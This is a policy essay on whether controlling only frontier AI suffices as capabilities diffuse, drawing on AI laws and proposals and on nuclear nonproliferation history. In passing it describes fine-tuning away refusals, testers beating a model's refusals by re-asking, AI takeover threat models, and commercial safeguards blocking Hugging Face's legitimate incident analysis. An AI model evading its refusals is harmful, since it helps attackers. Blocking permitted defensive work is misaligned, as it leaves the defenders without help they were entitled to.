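# Whether controlling only frontier AI is enough when older capabilities spread

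## What does it mean to control only the frontier?

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Many proposals for limiting the dangers of AI cover only the frontier. They would test, license, slow or halt work on the most advanced systems, and let everyone else reach the same level a year or two later. The assumption is that a catastrophe, especially one in which an AI system acts on its own, would take capabilities that only the newest systems have. Critics argue that some levels of capability, called absolute thresholds, are dangerous in themselves and stay dangerous once they are cheap, however far the frontier has advanced.

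### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A model has billions or trillions of weights, according to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human AI. Developers find good values for these weights through training, rather than writing a list of instructions as programmers do for ordinary software. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, scores the result, adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats. The finished weights determine what the model can do, but people cannot tell what that is by reading them, so developers learn a model's abilities largely by testing it.

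Most of the cost of building a leading AI system comes early in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes a first stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of material to improve it at some task or change how it responds. For instance, they use fine-tuning to make a model refuse requests for help with a crime. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and fine-tuning one costs far less. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can therefore skip the expensive stage and cheaply fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

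Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. Compute is an attractive target for regulation because only a handful of companies make the chips, and Aguirre proposes hard caps on it. But it is a rough proxy for capability. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations yields a better model each year. According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of recent gains has also come from fine-tuning and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more capable models over time.

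### Hosted models, downloaded models and agents

Most people use a leading model through its developer's website, app, or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for misuse, screen requests and answers, ban a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model.

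An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term "open source" is used more loosely, but properly implies that more is released, such as the training code and data. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, screening and bans all depend on control over access. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but users can often overcome its refusals quickly. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. Websites that host such models can delete their copies, which will stop casual users, but they can't delete copies that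 people have already downloaded.

Controls that developers place on their models also have drawbacks, including for defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company, which runs a main site for sharing open-weight models, first tried to analyse the logs of an attack with frontier models behind commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company instead ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which also kept the attacker's data in-house.

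What a model is designed to do is separate from who holds it. Tool AI is built to answer questions or do bounded tasks, without taking open-ended action of its own. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user, who does the driving. An autonomous agent pursues a goal through many steps without a human directing each one. It may write files, act on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents. Aguirre sees the worst danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would keep AI on the tool side by never combining all three in one system.

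The same model weights can serve as a tool that answers questions or as an agent that carries out tasks unsupervised. Developers often turn a model into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan, use other programs and act on the results. A company can decide which of these uses its service permits, but anyone who has the weights on their own computer can make that choice themselves.

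### Who trails the frontier, and how capabilities reach them

A trailing actor is anyone who builds, downloads or runs AI less capable than the frontier. Examples include a rival government with its own chip supply, a start-up, a university laboratory, a criminal gang and, in the episode above, Hugging Face. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to a particular group of trailing actors. The group must be specified because the lag differs so much between groups. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency may be able to steal a model or buy access through a middleman, while the volunteers who maintain public software can do neither. Keeping a model private could therefore delay the volunteers longer than the agency.

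Definitions of the frontier vary in breadth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model if it outperforms all those widely deployed for at least 12 months. Both thresholds rise as the technology improves, but a year's margin includes much that others would call trailing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of the best downloadable models at four months in May 2026, which would place them inside the frontier as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it. This report uses "frontier" to mean only the most capable systems, though a law with "frontier" in its title may well cover more.

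Capabilities get from the frontier to everyone else by four main routes:

- Open release: a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, and anyone with the hardware to run it has the capability that day.
- Cheaper retraining: chips and training methods improve until a second developer can afford to build, without any copy of the original, a model as good as the first one was.
- Distillation: a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it used its large R1 model to improve smaller ones.
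- Theft of weights: an intruder or insider takes the finished model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

A trailing actor needs only one of these routes to work. Commey models the situation by giving each route a constant rate of success, so that route *j* alone would take 1/λ_j years on average. The wait ends when the first route succeeds, so the rates add and the expected wait is 1/(λ_1 + λ_2 + …). For illustration, if each of four routes would take four years on average by itself, the expected wait with all four is one year. Perfect security against theft would remove one route and lengthen the expected wait to 16 months. The sum assumes that the routes are independent. This understates the wait if one obstacle slows several routes, as a shortage of chips would slow both retraining and distillation. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt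 that blocking any single route would delay a trailing actor much.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced. Someone who wants to know how fast the field is moving towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, can watch just the few projects with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of capability, such as Toner's example of being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive, but matching it costs less every year, so there are more people to watch.

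The same policy can work for the first kind of target and be useless for the second. Export controls on chips may well limit how many parties can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model, but they will not stop a person from setting up eight in a basement. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and eventually have to monitor anyone who owned enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

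Toner makes this argument about misuse, meaning harm that people do using AI, and excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control. It is less clear whether loss of control is a frontier problem or a fixed-capability problem, and much of the disagreement over frontier-only plans depends on the answer. If an AI system could take over only by being more capable than everything its opponents can use against it, then preventing a takeover is a frontier target. Pilz and colleagues describe the other possibility, that models above some level of performance are inherently uncontrollable. A leading developer may recognise this and decline to deploy such a model, but falling costs will keep giving more people the ability to build one. In that case, uncontrollable AI is a fixed-capability problem, like the power grid.

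### Three claims that often travel together

The case for controlling only the frontier can rest on any of three claims: that danger appears first at the frontier, that it exists only there, or that the lag before capabilities spread gives enough time to remove the danger. People often switch between these claims, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

Pilz and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting danger to appear first at the frontier. If capability grows with compute, whoever spends the most on compute will generally reach new capabilities first, including harmful ones. They allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's general language model GPT-3 took, and a specialised biological model that size might help someone design a weapon. A harmful ability can also go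 unnoticed until a model is in wide use. Toner adds that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case the danger would begin among trailing actors. For general-purpose models, it still seems right that danger usually appears first at the frontier.

Even if dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier, it does not follow that danger exists *only* there, which is a far stronger claim. Pilz and colleagues accept that order of arrival but expect the danger to spread, and they conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks for a time. The stronger claim would hold where harm depends on being ahead of everybody else. Automated share trading works roughly like this, since a slightly faster program captures the profit and last year's program earns little. Perhaps military domination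 by the owner of the best AI would too. But when a model helps someone make a pathogen, the number of people it kills depends on their immunity and their hospitals, and a better model elsewhere changes neither until somebody uses it for protection.

The claim that there is enough time concedes this point. It accepts that old capabilities stay dangerous until someone acts, and then bets on the speed of the response. Commey writes the condition for the case where a developer gives selected defenders early access to a model and releases it publicly later:

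T_P < min{T_S, τ}

Here T_P is the time at which the defenders have finished putting their protection in place, T_S is the time at which a capable adversary gets an equivalent model by any route, and τ is the date of public release. Protection counts only once it is deployed, so a software fix that a power company has not yet installed does not count. Toner calls the available interval an adaptation buffer. On present measurements it can be short, since AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. The inequality also has to hold separately for each dangerous capability, because an interval long enough for repairing software could be far too short for a new vaccine.

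Whether controlling only the frontier is enough depends on what a plan assumes and whether those assumptions are true. Compulsory testing of each new leading model for early warning needs only the claim about order. A rule that delays open releases by a year while defenders prepare works only if a year is long enough. A plan that permanently restrains the frontier and leaves everything below it alone needs the claim about order too. It also requires either that older capabilities are harmless in themselves or that defenders can make each one harmless before it reaches someone who would use it.

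## Why do many plans restrict only the most advanced systems?

Many laws and proposals that aim to prevent an AI catastrophe use training compute to determine which systems they cover. The usual reason, given in LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, is that compute is a proxy for capability, so a threshold can identify models that might be dangerous enough to justify reporting and testing. But a threshold set at the frontier falls behind as developers train larger models, unless someone raises it. Developers also learn to get more capability from the same compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. How a plan handles older capabilities therefore depends on who can change its threshold, and whether they can raise it, lower it or both.

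### Two laws and two proposals

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are already law. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the relevant part of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces SB 53 as enacted in September 2025. The two proposals are *Keep the Future Human*, which Aguirre last revised in March 2025, and *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to stop anyone for 20 years from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) draws on that plan to propose a licensing system for the United States.

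| Text | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP in training | A presumption of "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations in training | A public report on each new model's basic features and intended uses, and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
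| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | A ban |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP in training, or 10^17 FLOP per second for a data centre | A licence |

The European figure is only a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds it may contest the classification. The Commission may also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, and it must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Act's recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjustment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, since a given capability then takes less compute, but keeping up with larger training runs would mean raising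 it. The Act does not settle which matters more. In July 2026 the figure was still 10^25, the level that GPT-4 was the first to pass, so it covers models well behind the frontier.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the law's threshold should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. If the threshold rises as a result, the law could cover a model trained in 2026 and exempt an equally dangerous one trained in 2030. This approach may also spread beyond California. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing SB 53 and similar state laws into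 federal law, which would then override state laws.

Aguirre's cap starts as a fixed amount of compute, but its purpose is closer to holding capability fixed. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can prove that larger systems are safe. The compute counted for a distilled model includes its teacher's, so a developer could not get under the cap by training a small model on the outputs of a much larger one.

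Below the cap, Aguirre adds rules based on capability. A system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need government approval before training and, before deployment, a safety case, which is a reasoned demonstration that its risks are acceptably low. A system strong in only two of the three would need registration before training, as well as a safety case. According to the notes to Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, open-weight models should get no exemption, and an expert virology system probably belongs in a higher tier even if it is narrow and cannot act by itself. These rules would apply to trailing actors as well as those at the frontier.

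ControlAI also proposes both licences based on compute and prohibitions based on capability, which apply to models of any size. The prohibitions would cover AI that surpasses people in general tasks, escapes its designated environment or improves other AI systems. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would let a regulator delete a system that broke these prohibitions and prosecute its developer, and would let a board of experts redefine the thresholds. An earlier treaty draft co-written by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have banned training above 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and regulated all training above 10^21 FLOP.

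AI companies' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds instead of compute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluator of AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so its threshold doesn't move as other models improve. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could let it release a model because a rival had already released an equal one. SB 53 closes this loophole for dangerous information. A developer may disregard information that is already available, but only if people can find it in a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general model.

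But a company's policy governs only that company. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one developer can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### The case for concentrating on the frontier

A regulator can enforce a rule only against people it can find, and the builders of the largest systems are easy to find. Software is easy to copy across borders, but *Keep the Future Human* describes a supply chain for AI chips that runs through very few companies. ASML makes the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips themselves. Their cooperation would make a worldwide limit much easier to verify. The chips could also block connections to unapproved chips, stop working when a licence expires, or reveal roughly where they are, since the time a chip takes to answer a signal limits how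 far away it can be.

Aguirre's rough figures also show how much this argument depends on where the threshold is set. In 2025, about 100 of Nvidia's newest chips, worth some $5 million, could run AI at 10^18 FLOP per second. His cap is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take about 10,000 chips worth half a billion dollars, which few organisations own. ControlAI's licence for data centres starts at 10^17, or about ten chips costing $500,000, which a great many businesses could afford. Enforcement is easy when the threshold is high and gets harder as it falls, but a regulator who wants to hold capability fixed has to keep lowering it.

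Governments also learn the most from testing frontier systems. If a new model can break into a power company's network, officials learn that cheaper models will later be able to do the same. If they waited to run the test on a trailing model, they would have much less warning. California's legislators gave this as a reason for requiring prompt incident reports. Toner has doubts about restricting access, but she also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities because they give defenders an earlier start.

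Restricting only the most advanced systems also leaves most developers free to work. In July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Many of the new contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Requiring a license for each project would burden a very large number of people to catch a few. Aguirre expects tool AI to remain an enormous industry under his caps. Toner, one of the critics, thinks that seriously trying to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands would be both ineffective and harmful to freedom.

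The lag before others catch up may also give society time to learn. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote a plan to slow AI development, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a more modest version of the same idea, which starts with transparency and collects evidence for later regulation. By waiting, a government avoids writing detailed rules for dangers it does not yet understand.

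These are good reasons to restrict the most advanced systems first. They would justify leaving less advanced systems unrestricted only if the preparation happens, or if the danger disappears by itself once better systems exist.

### The argument from absolute thresholds

Critics of frontier-only control can accept nearly all of this and still object. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some catastrophic harms require only a fixed level of AI capability.
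2. The cost of reaching that level falls until a great many people can afford it.
3. Among that many people, some would use it to cause the harm.
4. Defences do not improve enough in the meantime to stop them.

If all four are true, a rule that merely delays the spread of the capability postpones the harm without preventing it.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain the first premise by describing a "gate", the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Reaching it takes expertise, money, materials and access, and AI can supply some of what they lack. An expert with a laboratory may need far less help than a novice. The gate doesn't move when someone elsewhere builds a better model. The premise has limits, however, because no current model can supply everything that some harms require.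 AI can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it does not provide centrifuges or uranium. An absolute threshold therefore applies only to a particular harm and a particular group of people.

Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Aguirre's notes cite a study in which a given performance at image recognition required 2.5 times less computation each year, and he accepts that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI followed the same trend. At that rate, a capability that took 10^27 FLOP when his cap began would take about 10^25 five years later, so a cap that never moved would permit systems far more capable than it was meant to allow.

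The third premise depends more on how many people have access than on how malicious they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access independently has a one-in-ten-million chance, *p*, of attempting a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt among *n* people is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 0.001% for 100 people and about 63% for ten million. In reality, malice is less evenly spread, and many attempts would fail. But the general public is still much more likely than a group of vetted employees to include someone who attempts an attack, even if the average member of each is equally decent.

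Toner accepts that there are enough would-be attackers in the world, and that society cannot at present reliably stop them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang conclude from similar premises that dangerous models must be kept from spreading, which she disputes because of the second premise. She also criticises supporters of open-source AI who show that restrictions would fail but don't address the danger that remains. She would instead make the fourth premise untrue by strengthening defences before equivalents of new models become freely available. She would lengthen that delay modestly where possible, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. She does not promise that this will work, and would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

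I find the argument persuasive for misuse, with the fourth premise as its weakest. 

Toner says she has heard people reject that premise outright, arguing that defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with an older one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but sees it as one of many defensive measures.

Toner excludes from her argument both goals that concern the frontier itself, such as tracking the field's progress, and the risk of AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, so she is less hopeful that adaptation would prevent a takeover. Her argument therefore does not count against a cap meant to prevent superintelligence. Extending it to autonomous agents would require showing separately that an agent behind the frontier could cause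 a catastrophe. People who see loss of control as mainly a problem inside leading laboratories would deny that.

### Who claims that older systems are safe?

None of the four texts claims that controlling only the most advanced systems is enough. Aguirre writes in *Chapter 8* that a compute cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems", and elsewhere that AI held to about human level "would still pose many risks". He makes the narrower assumption that massive computation is the only known way to make powerful general AI, so a hard cap can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on FLOP thresholds, but adds legal prohibitions on dangerous research.

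Other proposals leave out older capabilities as a result of their design, without calling them harmless. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating developers as organisations, perhaps once their yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. Such a threshold would cover a frontier company even if its latest model took little compute to train, but would miss a company that cheaply reproduced last year's model.

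People's public arguments can also differ from what they mean. When Toner presses people who call for keeping AI from spreading, she often finds that they worry at least as much about takeover as about misuse, and expect progress to be so fast that the restrictions would matter only briefly. Many want open releases delayed by a year or two, but to listeners they seem to be asking for permanent control of a fixed capability.

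California's legislators acknowledged the gap most openly, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 gives no test for deciding when that has happened. It encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to, and its yearly review is meant to keep the definitions at the frontier. LawAI had warned, in comments on the draft report that preceded the law, that efficiency gains and distillation could make models below a compute threshold worth covering.

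## What do the first nuclear weapons show about absolute danger?

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a technology whose earliest version stayed dangerous after far more powerful versions appeared. Their history helps show whether a fixed level of capability can be dangerous in itself, and whether the owner of the newest version can protect people from the old one. Nuclear controls have also inspired many proposals for controlling AI, but the comparison between nuclear and AI controls is much weaker.

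### From Hiroshima to the hydrogen bomb

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 released the energy of 16,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT respectively, according to the Radiation Effects Research Foundation (2017), a Japanese and American institute that studies the survivors. Both were fission bombs, which split heavy atoms. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen and can be far more powerful. The United States set off the first thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, at a Pacific atoll just over seven years after Hiroshima. According to the US Department of Energy's *October 31, 1952*, it released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT, which is 650 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

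Estimates of deaths from the atomic bombings in 1945 vary by nearly a factor of two. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) traces the lower figure, about 110,000 for the two cities, to American estimates from the 1940s. The higher figure, about 210,000, comes from Japanese and international scientists who re-estimated the toll in the 1970s and included groups the Americans had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to average the two figures.

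The City of Hiroshima estimates that about 350,000 people were there when the bomb fell and that roughly 140,000 of them had died by the end of the year. On those figures, a bomb of any size could have killed at most two and a half times as many people in Hiroshima. Larger bombs could destroy larger areas, but they could add little to the damage in a city that a small bomb was enough to ruin.

The hydrogen bomb also did not protect anyone from the atomic bomb. Its owner could threaten to retaliate, but could not use it to shield a city or treat burn victims. Air defences could shoot down some bombers, but they were a separate technology, and building bigger bombs did not improve them.

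Governments continued to treat it as intolerable for more countries to acquire even first-generation weapons. In 1963, more than ten years after Mike, President Kennedy warned that a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers would present the "greatest possible danger and hazard". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars countries that join without nuclear weapons from acquiring any, including small or old-fashioned ones. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites although Iran had no bomb. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that rejects most comparisons between AI and the bomb, cites those strikes as evidence that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes international politics.

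These policies are imperfect evidence of danger, because the nuclear powers also had selfish reasons for them. American analysts in the 1960s worried that new nuclear states would reduce American influence as well as make the world less stable. The deaths in 1945 are better evidence, because they show the danger regardless of anyone's motives.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret study of how hard it would be for another country to design a bomb. Analysts had earlier asked which country would become the fourth nuclear power. After France did in 1960, they began to speak of an "Nth country" because nobody knew how many more would follow. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has collected the material about the study that censors have released.

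The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a "credible nuclear weapons design" with a militarily significant yield. A yield counted as significant if a small number of the bombs would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations", regardless of how it compared with the yields of American weapons, which by then were hundreds of times more powerful than those of 1945.

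The physicists could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression wouldn't give anything away. They chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that the rulers of a real Nth country might have cared more about quick results. Despite choosing the more difficult type, the physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

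The study concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Dobson later recalled hearing from James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the final report, that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the frontier capability, without one. Three newcomers could thus reproduce the Hiroshima-era capability on paper 22 years later.

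Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also knew that a bomb could work, which was a great advantage over its inventors. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, telling Congress in 1945 that the explosion itself had given away "the big secret". AI developers give away a similar secret whenever they demonstrate a new ability, even if they publish nothing about how they achieved it.

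The larger limitation is that nobody built the bomb or had to obtain the plutonium for it. The report estimated that a suitable reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, which made the three physicists' salaries trivial by comparison. The experiment therefore showed that keeping designs secret was a weak barrier, and that any strong barrier had to be something else.

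### What nonproliferation controls

That barrier is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is useless for a bomb until a plant has concentrated one of its forms, uranium-235, and plutonium has to come from a reactor. Both processes take large facilities, scarce equipment and time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, measures this material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 it contains. Inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Some critics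 consider the thresholds too high, because a skilled designer can make a weapon with less. But the agency applies the same figures to every country, whether its physicists work from a 1940s design or a modern one.

The current dispute over Iran is also about nuclear material. As of November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to verify the status of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium since the bombing 17 months earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The agency called its lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". Iran's parliament was meanwhile discussing whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Leaving would remove the main legal basis for inspections.

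South Africa shows how little technical sophistication a country needs to build nuclear weapons once it has the material. In the 1970s and 1980s it enriched its own uranium and built six bombs of the same simple type as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The government planned to hint in a crisis that it had the bombs, and to reveal them if necessary, so that Western powers would step in on its side. A few bombs of a 1940s design were enough for this plan, because it did not depend on winning a nuclear war.

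South Africa then dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. The IAEA could check its account by working out how much enriched uranium the plant had produced and comparing that with what remained. It's hard to imagine an equivalent check on a country that said it had deleted every copy of an AI model.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exposed the weakest point in this system, which is that a country able to make its own material no longer needs to buy or steal any. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and lists of suppliers to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan and a network of middlemen later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received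 plans for a bomb that China had designed in the 1960s, so there was still a market for a weapon more than thirty years behind the frontier.

The network also shows how much work remains after the knowledge has leaked. Pakistan needed about a decade after Khan's return before it could probably assemble a bomb. Libya had the plans and parts for many centrifuges but no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003, shortly after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more components. Investigators had time to find the network because its customers needed thousands of precisely made parts to be manufactured and shipped.

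### The forecasts of the 1960s

When Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, there were four. At the end of the 1970s there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

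Nine nuclear-armed countries is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but it is hard to tell how much control over nuclear material contributed to this. American promises of protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. Other governments gave up pursuing nuclear weapons because of the expense, foreign pressure or a change of regime. Kennedy was also warning of a possibility that he wanted to prevent, so the outcome does not show that he misjudged the danger.

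Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that the limited success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That success may be fading. In 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document, and SIPRI describes the whole regime as weakening.

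The regime has also lasted despite failures. North Korea has perhaps 60 assembled warheads, about 0.5% of the world's total, and other governments have to account for them in their plans. Since 1963, about one country every 12 years has become a lasting nuclear state, and the world has so far lived with each. A single failure of AI controls might be much harder to live with if it gave the capability to everyone with a suitable computer.

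### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear precedent supports the view that a dangerous capability can stay dangerous after the frontier has moved on. It does not show that the methods used to control nuclear weapons would work on AI. Most published objections to the nuclear analogy are about those methods, and someone can accept all of these objections and still believe in absolute thresholds.

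One objection is that AI has no counterpart to plutonium. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly moved them to China in large numbers, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own.

Physical material is also easier to control because nobody can copy it. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the owner has a kilogram less, and an inspector can find the gap. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing, and anyone with a copy can make more. Stolen centrifuge drawings gave Pakistan the start of a ten-year industrial project, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. Controls on weights therefore have to prevent the first uncontrolled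 copy.

The quantity and enrichment of uranium needed for a bomb have also stayed roughly the same. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. Toner's thought experiment describes the opposite case, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium at lower and lower enrichment. Suppose, for illustration, that the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 had halved every year. It would be 24 grams after ten years and 24 milligrams after twenty, roughly the amount in a tonne of ordinary soil.

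Toner concludes that inspections in that world would become both more invasive and less effective. The image-recognition study that Aguirre cites found that computing requirements fell by more than half each year, so the imaginary uranium is a better guide to AI than real uranium. The thought experiment is a reason not to rely on controlling access, but it leaves the bomb's destructive power unchanged, even if the bomb is made from garden soil.

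Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, reach a similar conclusion from the release of DeepSeek's cheap, downloadable models. They argue that nobody can monitor such models once people run them locally, so an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient. They propose borrowing from climate policy instead, by taxing AI products according to the risks those products create. Their argument is weaker for nuclear weapons than for some other dangers they discuss, because a terrorist group with excellent design advice would still need fissile material. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that design was never the main obstacle.

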